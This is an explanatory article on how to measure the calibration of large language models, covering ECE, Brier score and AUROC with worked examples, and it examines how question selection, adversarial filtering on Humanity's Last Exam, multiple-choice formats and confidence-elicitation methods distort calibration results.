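# Benchmarks for the calibration of language models: what an unbiased test of reliability requires

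## What calibration is and what a test of it needs

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A large language model can give each answer a confidence, a number from 0 to 1 that represents the probability that the answer is correct. The model is calibrated if 80% of its answers with confidence 0.8 are correct, and the same holds at every other confidence level. It is overconfident if its answers are correct less often than its confidence implies, and underconfident if they are correct more often.

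A calibrated model still makes mistakes, but at the rate its confidence implies. As Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, it will be wrong on 30% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence. This makes its confidence useful for decisions, such as which answers a human expert should check.

The usual formal definition comes from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, who studied programs that sort images and documents into classes. For question answering it reads:

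P(correct | confidence = q) = q, for every q between 0 and 1.

Correctness is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The probability runs over a whole population of questions, so a single answer cannot be calibrated or miscalibrated. Strictly speaking, neither can a model until someone says which questions it is supposed to answer, because it could meet the condition on school chemistry and fail it on tax law. As Guo and colleagues also note, nobody can check the condition exactly, because confidence can take any value between 0 and 1 and a finite test has few answers, or none, at any particular value. Testers therefore sort answers into bins of similar confidence.

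### Ten answers, worked through

Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right. It gives four answers a confidence of 0.9, four a confidence of 0.6 and two a confidence of 0.3, so each confidence level can serve as a bin.

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Gap | Gap × share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.15 (over) | 0.06 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.10 (over) | 0.04 |
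| 0.3 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 (under) | 0.04 |

A reliability diagram plots the share of answers that are correct (vertical) against confidence (horizontal). A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Here the points for 0.9 and 0.6 lie below it, which means overconfidence, and the point for 0.3 lies above it. Some authors swap the axes. *A Survey of Confidence Estimation and Calibration in Large Language Models* (Geng, Cai and colleagues, 2023) places overconfidence above the diagonal, which is right only if confidence is on the vertical axis. The diagram also doesn't show how many answers each point is based on, which is two for the point at 0.3.

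Meteorologists made such comparisons long before language models existed. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) compares the forecast probabilities with the observed frequencies for 85 rain forecasts. When the forecasters gave rain a chance of 80% or more, it rained half the time.

The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. It is the average gap between confidence and share correct, with each bin weighted by its size:

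ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |share correct in bin − average confidence in bin|

For the ten answers, the ECE is 0.06 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.14. The vertical bars in the formula remove the sign of each gap, so underconfidence cannot offset overconfidence. Comparing the model's average confidence (0.66) with its accuracy (0.60) would show a gap of only 0.06, because the underconfidence at 0.3 would offset part of the overconfidence elsewhere.

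The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence in each answer and the outcome (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). A correct answer at 0.9 adds 0.01 to the sum, and a wrong one adds 0.81. The squared differences for the ten answers add up to 0.84 at confidence 0.9, 1.04 at 0.6 and 0.58 at 0.3. The total is 2.46, so the Brier score is 0.246. Lower is better, and the scale runs from 0 to 1. Brier summed over both outcomes, rain and no rain, so his scale runs to 2 and his figures are twice as large. He wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by "hedging", or reporting something other than what they believe.

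Is 0.246 good? A model that attached a confidence of 0.6 to all ten answers would have scored 0.24, slightly better, with an ECE of zero. A standard decomposition of the Brier score shows why:

- The outcomes themselves contribute 0.24, the score of that constant forecast.
- The squared calibration gaps, averaged over the answers, add 0.021. Forecasters call this part reliability.
- The differences in accuracy between the bins take off 0.015. Forecasters call this part resolution, and it is larger when high-confidence answers are right much more often than low-confidence ones.

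The invented model's confidence slightly separates right answers from wrong ones, but miscalibration worsens its score by more than this separation improves it. Brier's forecasters did much better by the same measure. Ten of their forecasts scored 0.19 on his scale, where lower is better, while a constant forecast at the observed frequency of rain would have scored 0.42.

### Calibration, accuracy and discrimination

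Resolution is related to discrimination, the ability of confidence to separate correct answers from wrong ones. The common measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting one half. A value of 0.5 means that confidence separates the two no better than chance, and 1 means that it separates them perfectly. The ten answers above form 24 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 11 pairs and ties in 8, so the AUROC is (11 + 8/2)/24, or 0.625.

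Accuracy, calibration and discrimination can come apart completely. Here are three invented models, each with ten answers:

| Good at | Correct answers | Confidence | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 9 of 10 | 0.5 on every answer | 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Calibration only | 3 of 10 | 0.3 on every answer | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| Discrimination only | 3 of 10 | 0.99 on the correct answers, 0.90 on the wrong ones | 0.3 | 0.63 | 1 | 0.57 |

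The calibrated model is an example from *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026). Its confidence matches its accuracy but is nearly useless, because it doesn't show which three answers to keep. It also has the best Brier score of the three models, although the accurate model answers three times as many questions correctly. Used this way, the Brier score evaluates a model's confidence, so a test that reports it must report accuracy separately.

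Accuracy and calibration can also diverge in real systems, though less sharply. Guo and colleagues compared an older five-layer image classifier with a newer 110-layer one. The newer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while the older network's average confidence nearly matched its accuracy.

Calibration can also improve greatly while discrimination stays the same. Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models*, tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into a search engine. Its ECE was very poor, at 0.539. Temperature scaling, a correction that rescales all confidences with a single fitted number, reduced the ECE to 0.016 but left the AUROC at 0.617. The AUROC could hardly have changed because, as Grimbly explains,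 a correction that keeps the answers in the same order of confidence leaves every pairwise comparison the same.

The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared several sources of confidence on the same 842 questions about facts and mathematics, of which small Qwen2.5 models had answered 28% correctly. Agreement among repeated answers had a clearly worse ECE than the confidence the models stated in words (0.070 against 0.037), but it had twice the resolution (0.064 against 0.032) and a better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). The stated confidence had a low ECE because it stayed close to the overall success rate, so a benchmark that reported only ECE would have ranked the less informative signal higher.

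Some researchers conclude that tests should measure discrimination. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses the AUROC because stated confidence is often on the wrong scale, and the AUROC depends only on how answers rank by confidence. That is sensible if the only task is to pick out the most doubtful answers for review, but it does not help a user who reads "90% sure" and has to decide whether to act on it.

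### The parts of a calibration test

Any test of calibration needs questions, answers with a confidence attached, labels that record which answers are correct, and a score that compares the confidences with the labels.

The questions stand in for the population in the definition. Most tests borrow them from benchmarks that their makers built to measure accuracy.

A model's confidence can be measured in several ways. Token probability is the probability the model assigns internally to the text of its answer. Verbalized confidence is the model's answer, in words or numbers, to a question about how sure it is. With repeated sampling, the tester asks the model the same question many times and uses the share of answers that agree as the confidence. These methods measure different things, so a calibration result describes the model and the method together.

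The correctness labels usually come from an answer key, which is the set of reference answers supplied with the benchmark, and a grader (a rule, program, model or person) that decides whether an answer matches the key. The formula refers to whether an answer is in fact correct, but a test records whether the grader accepted it, so wrong labels cause errors in the measured calibration. For example, if a calibrated model gives 100 answers at confidence 0.95 and gets 95 right, but the grader wrongly rejects five of the right answers, measured accuracy falls to 90% and the model looks overconfident by five percentage points.

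Papers discuss the score more than any other part of a calibration test. It is computed last, and the calculation assumes the labels are correct, even if earlier steps introduced errors.

### Three meanings of "unbiased"

People who ask for an unbiased test of calibration can mean three different things.

They may mean that the questions represent the intended use. Grimbly tested seven models on translations of the same multiple-choice questions and found that their token probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.82 in English and 0.60 in 16 African languages. When Grimbly kept the same models and method but used only the hardest English questions, so that accuracy in English matched accuracy in the African languages, the difference almost disappeared. Neither comparison is simply the right one, so a benchmark has to specify which population its questions represent.

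In statistics, an estimate is "unbiased" if it is right on average over many repetitions of the test. Guo and colleagues note that the share of correct answers in a bin is an unbiased estimate of the model's accuracy in that bin. The ECE calculated from these shares is biased, however, because it counts chance deviations in either direction as error. In the worked example, four answers at confidence 0.9 can never be exactly 90% correct, so even a perfectly calibrated model would show a gap.

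"Unbiased" can also mean treating topics and groups of people equally. Suppose a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.8, and is right 90% of the time on questions about one country and 70% of the time on questions about another. With equal numbers of questions about each, it is right 80% of the time overall and its ECE is zero. Yet people who ask about the second country get overconfident answers. *A Survey of Calibration Process for Black-Box LLMs* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2024) warns of such unequal errors across groups and tasks, and adds that they are hard to find and correct in models whose inner workings outsiders can't see.

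A test can succeed in one sense and fail in another. A large random sample of real user questions represents the intended use well but may contain too few questions from a small language community to measure calibration for that community.

### Who is asking for calibration benchmarks

Two surveys of the field have asked for better test material. In one of them, published in December 2024, Xie and colleagues called for a "multi-dimensional, multi-stage benchmark" because the labels depend on what counts as correct, which differs from task to task. Correctness may mean factual accuracy in one task, logical coherence in another and human readers' satisfaction in a third, and a calibration result changes with the definition.

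Abbasli and colleagues, whose systematic review first appeared in April 2025, observe "a lack of calibration-specific datasets for unbiased reliability evaluation" of language models. They make this brief remark in a paragraph about the availability of code and data, then ask for "more representative" datasets, which suggests that they were thinking of the choice of questions. Their own experiments are better evidence of the problem. Lacking anything more specific, they used three existing question sets and judged answers partly by BLEU, a measure of word overlap with a reference text. GPT-4's average BLEU on trivia questions fell from 0.72 to 0.05 when the model reasoned step by step before answering. They attribute such drops largely to the length of the answers. If correctness depends on a measure like BLEU, a model can look overconfident because its answers are long.

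The demand continued in November 2026, when Hu and colleagues called for a "holistic calibration benchmark suite". They also reviewed the technical reports of major models released since GPT-4. GPT-4's report included calibration curves, but none of the later reports they list, up to those for GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, measured whether confidence matched correctness. Their most immediate request, more modest than a new suite, is that every benchmark report calibration next to accuracy. That would be easy to do, and it would be enough if existing question sets and answer keys were fit for the purpose.

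## Choosing the questions: difficulty and selection

A model can look overconfident on one set of questions and underconfident on another just because the first set is harder. Overconfidence is usually largest on hard questions, and easy ones often produce underconfidence. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect and have described it in people since the 1970s. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found it in language models too. They fixed their analysis plan in advance, gave 11 models six sets of questions, and asked for a confidence from 0 to 1 with each answer (in multiple-choice sets, a probability for every option).

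Across all the sets, the models were 88% confident and 79% correct, so they were overconfident by nine points. The gap on individual sets was often very different from that average. The table shows confidence minus accuracy, in percentage points, for three of the models on four of the sets, with accuracy in brackets.

| Question set | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | GPT-4o | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT-AR (logic puzzles from a law school admission test) | +39 (42%) | +50 (36%) | −15 (97%) |
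| BoolQ (yes/no questions on general knowledge) | +12 (83%) | +8 (85%) | −3 (86%) |
| SciQ (science questions) | −5 (97%) | −5 (97%) | −15 (98%) |
| SAT-EN (questions about a reading passage) | −14 (98%) | −14 (93%) | −22 (98%) |

GPT-4o would look grossly overconfident if tested only on the logic puzzles, but underconfident if tested only on the reading passages. Difficulty also depends on the model. The puzzles that were hard for GPT-4o were easy for o3, which was underconfident on them. o3's average confidence stayed between 76% and 83% on all four sets.

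The puzzle results also involve unintended selection. To compare all the models on the same questions, Michael and colleagues dropped every question that any model failed to answer in a readable form, which cut the logic puzzles from 230 to 86. If long or difficult puzzles cause more of these failures, the remaining 86 are easier than the original set. The researchers also left out 54 answers in which a model hedged with words such as "maybe", though these are exactly the answers a calibration test should examine.

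### LifeEval

Because logic puzzles differ from reading passages in more than difficulty, Michael and colleagues built LifeEval, which varies the difficulty but keeps the task the same. Its 808 questions are about American life expectancy. For each question, the model gets a person's sex and an age the person has reached, guesses the age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth.

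Official US life tables supply the true probability. For a guess g and a radius of r years it is

P(death between ages g − r and g + r) = Σ S(i) × q(i), summed over every age i from g − r to g + r.

Here S(i) is the probability that someone of the stated sex and age lives to at least age i, and the other factor, q(i), is the probability that someone who reaches age i dies at that age. The same tables give the best possible guess and its chance of success. LifeEval defines difficulty as 1 minus that chance, so it can be calculated without running a model. Readers can also see the difficulty from the question, since a guess is less likely to be right within one year than within 20.

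The models' guesses were close to the best possible, which would succeed 56.8% of the time on average. Ten of the 11 models reached 53% or more. Their confidence was much less accurate. At a radius of one year they were overconfident, with 34.2% confidence in guesses that had a 9.6% chance of being right. At 20 years they were underconfident, with 80.5% confidence and a 92.0% chance of being right.

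The mix of questions can therefore easily change the overall verdict. A test with only one-year questions would measure 25 points of overconfidence. If one third were one-year questions and two thirds were 20-year questions, the average would be close to zero, although the models' behavior would be the same.

Michael and colleagues also measured how steeply each model's overconfidence rises with difficulty. A slope of 0 means that confidence falls as fast as the chance of success, and a slope of 1 means that confidence does not change with difficulty. The six chat models averaged 0.73. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996, and its stated confidence averaged about 80% and barely changed with the radius. The five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, averaged 0.17.

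Some of that advantage may come from memory, because the life tables are public. The researchers had another model check whether the answers drew on specific values from the tables. It found strong signs of this in more than 70% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in half of o3's, but in only one of Claude Sonnet 3.7's. Yet Sonnet 3.7 had a slope of just 0.18, so memory is probably not the whole explanation. The hard-easy effect also persisted among answers that showed no sign of memorized values.

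### How filtering creates overconfidence

Makers of accuracy benchmarks want questions that current models can't answer, since a test that every model passes cannot rank them. A common method is adversarial filtering, in which they test each candidate question on some existing models and keep it only if those models fail. This is reasonable for measuring progress in accuracy, but it badly damages a calibration test.

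A model that answers 1,000 questions, states a confidence of 0.8 on every one and gets 800 right is perfectly calibrated on that set. If a benchmark keeps only the 200 questions the model missed, its accuracy on them is zero and its confidence is still 0.8, so it looks overconfident by 80 percentage points.

Filtering also distorts the measured calibration of models that took no part in it. Suppose a second model also states 0.8 throughout and gets 800 of the 1,000 questions right, but misses only half of the 200 that the first model missed. On the filtered set it is 50% correct and looks overconfident by 30 points. On the 800 discarded questions it is right 700 times, or 87.5%, and would look underconfident by 7.5 points, so the filter has produced a hard-easy effect in a calibrated model.

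The filter distorts the second model's result more when the two models share more of their mistakes. The second model would still look calibrated if it missed only 20% of the filtered questions, the same rate as on other questions, but it would look as bad as the first if it missed all of them. A leaderboard can therefore rank two equally calibrated models far apart because one of them makes mistakes more like those of the models used for filtering.

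Better discrimination reduces the distortion without removing it. If the first model had stated 0.95 on 500 questions and 0.65 on the other 500, and had been calibrated at both levels, it would have missed 25 of the first group and 175 of the second. Its average confidence on those 200 misses would have been 69%, so it would have looked overconfident by 69 points instead of 80. The distortion arises because the filter uses the outcome, which is unknown when the model states its confidence. It would disappear only if the model gave zero confidence to every wrong answer.

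### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a prominent benchmark of 2,500 expert-level academic questions, and its developers publish calibration errors alongside accuracy. The developers, who are the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium, describe how they built the exam in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). They screened submissions using GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, plus o1-mini and o1-preview for questions without images. A free-text question passed only if every model answered it incorrectly, while a multiple-choice question could pass if one model answered correctly, to allow for lucky guesses. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed this check and went on to human reviewers.

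The developers then tested models on the finished exam, including the four used to screen every question. They report a root mean square (RMS) calibration error, which squares the gap in each bin, averages the squares and takes the square root, so large gaps count for more than they do in the ECE. Most models had errors above 70%. For comparison, the last column of the table shows the error each model would have had if it had given the same answers with 100% confidence, which equals its share of wrong answers.

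| Model | Helped screen the questions | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (%) | Error at constant 100% confidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.7 | 89 | 97 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.1 | 84 | 96 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 4.6 | 88 | 95 |
| o1 | Yes | 8.0 | 83 | 92 |
| DeepSeek R1 (text questions only) | No | 8.5 | 73 | 92 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | No | 7.8 | 75 | 92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 21.6 | 72 | 78 |
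| GPT-5 | No | 25.3 | 50 | 75 |

The screening models got a few questions right because their answers vary from one run to the next. Their calibration errors are weak evidence of how they behave on ordinary questions, since the exam consists almost entirely of questions they had already failed. DeepSeek R1 and Claude 4 Sonnet were about as accurate as o1 and had calibration errors eight to ten points lower, as one would expect if filtering raises the errors of the screening models most. But those two models may simply state lower confidence.

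The developers reasonably argue that models with such low accuracy should recognize their uncertainty. Questions about the tendons of hummingbirds or the pronunciation of Biblical Hebrew look difficult, and a model that states 90% confidence on nearly all of them is failing to take that into account. But the published calibration errors combine this failure with the effect of the filter, and separating the two would require the models' confidence on the questions that the filter rejected. Some answer keys are also wrong, which inflates the calibration errors further, as do grading instructions that record a confidence of 100% when a model gives none.

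Recent models are much more accurate, and higher accuracy alone lowers the calibration error of a model that always states 100% confidence. According to the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had an accuracy of 45.9% and a calibration error of 50% in February 2026. Always stating 100% would have produced an error of 54%. On the leaderboard of Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* page, updated in September 2026, the most accurate model has an accuracy of 54.8% and a calibration error of 39%. Always stating 100% would have given that model an error of 45%.

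The next two models on the leaderboard both have an accuracy of about 46.5%, but one has a calibration error of 20% and the other 51%. Different overlap with the screening models could explain part of this gap, but probably not all 31 points. The first model's confidence is evidently much closer to its success rate on this exam, but it may not be better calibrated elsewhere, because a model can get a low error on a hard test by always reporting low confidence.

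Something similar happened with o3 in April 2025. Han, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI’s o3 and o4-mini?*, noticed that o3's calibration error on the exam was only 34%, while o1's was 83%. To test whether o3's confidence tracked its accuracy, they kept its answers and replaced each confidence with a random number between 0 and 100. The error rose only to 36%, an insignificant difference. o3's own confidence values were spread almost evenly over the whole scale, and a plot of accuracy against confidence showed no strong relationship. For o1, random confidence gave an error of 45%, far lower than the 83% from its own confidence.

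Han and colleagues then gave the models GSM8K, a set of simple mathematics problems that all of them could solve. The ranking reversed:

| Model | Humanity's Last Exam: accuracy / confidence / error (%) | GSM8K: accuracy / confidence / error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 8.0 / 93 / 83 | 96.4 / 100 / 4 |
| o3 | 20.3 / 55 / 34 | 96.7 / 84 / 24 |

On GSM8K, o1's calibration looked excellent because nearly every answer was correct, which made near-certainty appropriate. o3 was clearly underconfident, though a small change to the prompt cut its error to 9%. Testing on only one of the two benchmarks would not have revealed both models' tendencies. In o3's favor, its average confidence was 29 points lower on the exam than on the easy problems, so it did distinguish between the two sets, although its confidence did not separate right answers from wrong ones within the exam.

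The exam is still getting harder. Scale Labs reports that the September 2026 version of HLE-Rolling, an updated edition, replaced some easy questions with harder ones that the developers had held back. If "easy" means that current models answer such questions correctly, this is another round of filtering. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists the original exam as a legacy test and uses a version called HLE-Diamond in its current index. Scale Labs' leaderboard overview gives a top accuracy of 60.6% on Diamond but no calibration errors.

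### The same argument about people

Psychologists debated question selection at length in the 1990s. Gerd Gigerenzer, Ulrich Hoffrage and Heinz Kleinbölting argued in 1991 that much of people's apparent overconfidence came from how test questions were chosen. In their theory, people answer a question such as "Which city is larger?" using cues like whether a city has a team in the top football league, and their confidence reflects how well a cue has worked in the past. Researchers who write quiz questions tend to choose surprising ones, where usually reliable cues fail. When Gigerenzer and his colleagues asked people to compare the populations of randomly drawn German cities, overconfidence almost disappeared, though it persisted on a conventional set of general-knowledge questions. Peter Juslin tested the effect of selection directly in 1994 and also found much more overconfidence on questions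 that people had picked informally than on questions drawn at random.

Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu offered a different explanation in the same year. Random error in stated confidence is enough to produce a hard-easy effect, even without slanted selection. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on each of 500 easy questions and a 60% chance on each of 500 hard ones. Its internal estimates of these chances are correct, but a quarter of the time its stated confidence is the figure for the other group. Its average confidence and its accuracy are both 75%. On the easy questions, however, its average confidence is 82.5%, which is too low, and on the hard ones it is 67.5%, which is too high.

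Michael and colleagues consider this the simplest explanation of the hard-easy effect in general. It suggests that the pattern can arise without vanity in people or a trained tendency toward bold answers in models. But a user who relies on the stated confidence is still misled. In the example, the model is right only 82.5% of the time when it gives 90% confidence. If the pattern comes from unrepresentative question selection instead, the confidence may be reliable for the questions that users actually ask.

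The replies showed that random sampling does not remove every bias. In 1992 Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky asked people to compare randomly chosen pairs of American states and still found overconfidence on the harder comparisons. Joshua Klayman, Jack Soll and colleagues reported in 1999 that people were only slightly overconfident on randomly drawn two-option questions, but badly overconfident when they had to give a range that would contain the true value. However, in a 2000 review, Juslin, Anders Winman and Henrik Olsson found almost no average overconfidence in studies with representative questions, and traced much of the remaining hard-easy effect to statistical artifacts. So for people, the choice of questions explains a large part of the overconfidence on two-option tests, but much less of the overconfidence in range estimates.

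Language models are also somewhat overconfident on questions that no one has filtered against them. On LifeEval, the models were 25 points too confident about guesses whose difficulty was visible to them. BoolQ is closer to ordinary use, since it consists of yes/no questions that people typed into a search engine. Ten of the 11 models in the study by Michael and colleagues were overconfident on it, by 8 to 17 points, and o3 was slightly underconfident. Wrong answer keys may account for some of this overconfidence. These gaps are far smaller than the errors of 70% and more on Humanity's Last Exam, and are probably a better guide to what users of those models encountered.

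### What the question set needs

A calibration test should start from a stated population of questions, such as the yes/no questions that users of a search engine asked in a given month, or the questions that clients sent to a tax adviser. "Difficult academic questions" is too vague, because it doesn't specify which questions belong and in what proportions. "Questions that last year's models got wrong" is precise, but users don't choose their questions that way.

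The questions should then be a random sample from that population. A benchmark can still deliberately include a larger share of hard questions, provided that its makers record how they drew them. In the example with 1,000 questions, they could keep all 200 that the first model missed and a random 100 of the 800 it answered correctly, and count each of those 100 eight times. The second model would get 100 of the 200 right and, on average, 87.5 of the 100. Its weighted accuracy would be (100 + 8 × 87.5) / 1,000, or 80%, which matches its confidence. Humanity's Last Exam could have kept a random sample of the rejected questions in this way, though even the full pool would have represented only questions that contributors submitted in the hope that a model would get them wrong.

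Testers also change the population of questions if they drop a question for every model because one model refuses, hedges or gives an unreadable answer. This may have happened with the 86 logic puzzles. Testers should report how many questions they drop and at which levels of difficulty.

The questions should vary widely in difficulty, since a set on which every model scores 5% or 97% can test only one end of the confidence scale. Benchmark designers should set the difficulty levels without using the answers of the models under test. LifeEval calculates them. For exam questions, designers can use the success rates of past human candidates, although what is hard for people may be easy for a model. A separate panel of models is a weaker substitute because its mistakes overlap with those of the models under test, but it does no harm if designers use it to sort questions into levels and weight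 each level by its share of the question population. Designers should report results for each level next to the overall figure and note that a hard-easy effect does not prove miscalibration when the model could not tell which questions were hard.

Finally, every result needs trivial baselines computed on the same answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, constant certainty and random confidence would have helped most. A third baseline is a constant confidence equal to the model's accuracy on a separate sample from the same population. Like the constant forecast in the earlier ten-answer example, it has almost no calibration error, so the comparison should use the Brier score. With o3's accuracy of 20.3% on the exam, this constant would score about 0.16, while uniformly random confidence scores 0.33 at any accuracy. A model whose confidence carries useful information about its individual answers should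 score below 0.16.

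## How the answer and the confidence are asked for

After choosing the questions, a tester must decide what format the model should answer in and how to obtain its confidence. These decisions can change the measured calibration error by tens of percentage points on the same questions, and can also reverse the ranking of two sources of confidence.

### What multiple choice does to calibration

A model that picks at random among k options is right 1/k of the time, or 25% of the time with four options. In free text, a random guess is almost never right. Suppose a model can recall the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has no idea about the other 40, and its average confidence is 75% in either format. The verdict depends on the format and on the quality of the wrong options:

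| Format | Correct answers | Verdict at 75% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | 60 | Overconfident by 15 points |
| Four options, blind guesses on the other 40 | 60 + 10 = 70 | Overconfident by 5 points |
| Four options, two of them obviously wrong | 60 + 20 = 80 | Underconfident by 5 points |

In the last row, the model eliminates two weak options and guesses between the other two. A better-calibrated model would raise its confidence to match, but the test would then partly measure how well the model judges the options, and people who ask open questions don't supply any.

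Lucky guesses also limit the scores a model can reach. If the same model reports its chances perfectly, with a confidence of 1 on the 60 answers it recalls and the true chance of success on the rest, its free-text Brier score is 0 and its AUROC is 1. With four options and blind guesses, it is still perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score rises to 0.075 and its AUROC falls to 0.93, because the ten lucky guesses get the same confidence as the 30 unlucky ones. Scores from the two formats are therefore not comparable, even for a model that reports its chances perfectly.

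Giving a model options also limits how low its measured confidence can be. Testers often take the probabilities of the option letters and rescale them to add up to 1. With four options, the largest is then at least 0.25, even if the model finds every option unlikely. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) tests three models that select from lists, including GPT-6 Luna Decisions, on lists with no correct choice. Their average confidence was still 0.49 to 0.71 on lists from HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, and 0.74 to 0.87 on lists of software tools and of European human rights cases.

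A "none of the above" option lets a model reject the whole list. The three models selected it for at least 93% of lists of random choices, which were easy to reject. They selected it only 7% to 37% of the time for human rights lists with the original, more plausible wrong choices.

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, tested 28 models on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. When they replaced the correct option with "none of the above", accuracy typically dropped by 30% to 50%. DeepSeek-V3, one of the strongest models in the test, fell from 90.8% to 65.7%. In one experiment the paper cites, students' average score also fell, from 0.61 to 0.42. When "none of the above" replaced a wrong option instead, the models' results stayed close to the originals.

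Confidence hardly fell with the extra difficulty, as GPT-4o-mini's probability for its chosen letter dropped by only 0.03 on average. This figure should be read with some caution, because the models reasoned in writing before choosing a letter, and the letter may largely follow from that reasoning. The wording of the option also affected accuracy. GPT-4o-mini was right 38% of the time with "Answer not found" and 48% of the time with "None of the above".

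Option order causes a subtler error, since models tend to prefer certain letters or positions. Suppose a model that knows nothing about a subject always gives option A a probability of 0.4 and the other three 0.2 each, so it chooses A with 40% confidence. If the correct answers are spread evenly over the letters, it is right 25% of the time and looks overconfident by 15 percentage points. If 40% of the correct answers happen to be at A, it looks perfectly calibrated. Asking the question four times, with each option once in each position, and averaging the probabilities would give every option 0.25, the right figure for a model that knows nothing. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) instead avoided position effects by presenting each option in a separate prompt and asking whether it was correct.

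### The same questions in both formats

*Mind the Confidence Gap* (2025) compares the two formats by having nine models answer the same questions from three datasets, once in free text and once with four options. The smaller models gained the most accuracy from the options. Larger models were better calibrated overall but still overconfident in free text, and the wrong options misled them on relatively more questions. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the options raised the ECE of GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo. Options corrected overconfidence better on questions about people than on those about places.

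Guessing alone would produce part of this pattern. If a weak model can answer 10% of the questions in free text, it gets 32.5% right when it has four options and guesses blindly on the rest, while a strong model that can answer 80% gets 85%. If neither changes its confidence, the weak model's overconfidence shrinks by 22.5 points and the strong model's by five. So a lower ECE with answer options is poor evidence that a model has become better at judging its own answers.

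Matched comparisons like this are still rare. Müller and colleagues list converting multiple-choice tasks into open ones as future work, and the study of 80 models described below used only multiple choice. One reason is that free-text answers are harder to grade.

### Long answers

A long answer can contain a final result, dozens of claims and the reasoning that connects them, and a stated confidence could refer to any of these. If a text makes ten independent claims and each has a 95% chance of being true, the probability that all ten are true is 0.95^10, or about 60%. A confidence of 95% is calibrated for each claim but about 35 percentage points too high for the text as a whole. The prompt has to specify what the confidence refers to, and the grader has to judge the same thing.

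Müller and colleagues built a large benchmark of long scientific answers and attached confidence to the conclusion of each. Its seven datasets range from simple arithmetic to GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Twelve models answered 250 questions from each set ten times, with a separate prompt for each option in the multiple-choice sets. A separate experiment on option letters brought the number of models to 20. The benchmark contains 685,000 responses, averaging 286 tokens (words or parts of words) on the easiest arithmetic set and 2,403 on GPQA.

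They applied four methods to the same stored responses, so differences between the methods cannot come from differences in the answers:

- **Verbalized confidence.** The model states the probability that its answer is correct.
- **P(True).** The model judges its own answer as true or false, and the tester reads the token probability of "true".
- **Claim-conditioned probability.** A second model checks whether the likely alternatives to each token would contradict the text. The method turns this into a confidence for each token and multiplies these confidences together.
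- **Answer consistency.** The confidence is the share of the ten responses that reach the same conclusion.

Only answer consistency tracked accuracy well. Verbalized confidence clustered on a few high values, and P(True) was close to 1 for many models whether or not the answer was right. Claim-conditioned probability was almost always close to zero because it multiplies the confidences of individual tokens. For 1,000 tokens with a confidence of 0.99 each, the product is about 0.00004. Many other studies use the geometric mean, which would be 0.99 in this example. Neither figure is a plausible estimate of the chance that the conclusion is right.

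In their headline comparison, Müller and colleagues summarize each method by the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins, counting every bin equally. A model whose accuracy was exactly half its confidence at every level would get a perfect correlation despite being badly overconfident. They also publish calibration plots and ECE values, which can reveal such a gap. The multiple-choice results are for judgments about single options. With one correct option in four, a model that rejected everything would be right 75% of the time, so these results are not comparable with tests in which a model picks one option. Every task had a definite answer that a program could check, so the good result for answer consistency may not carry over to essays or advice.

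### Token probability

At each step, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token. In a multiple-choice test the uncertainty is concentrated in one token, the option letter, whereas in free text it is spread over the whole answer, as *I-CALM* (2026) points out. Testers usually combine the token probabilities of a free-text answer with a geometric mean, so that long answers don't automatically get low scores:

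token confidence = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a token confidence of 0.71, which is their geometric mean, while their product is 0.36. Both numbers measure how predictable the wording is to the model, so a true answer in unusual words can have a lower probability than a common misconception.

The method needs access to token probabilities, which some companies don't provide. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, tested 80 models but had no usable token probabilities for the ones from Anthropic and DeepSeek.

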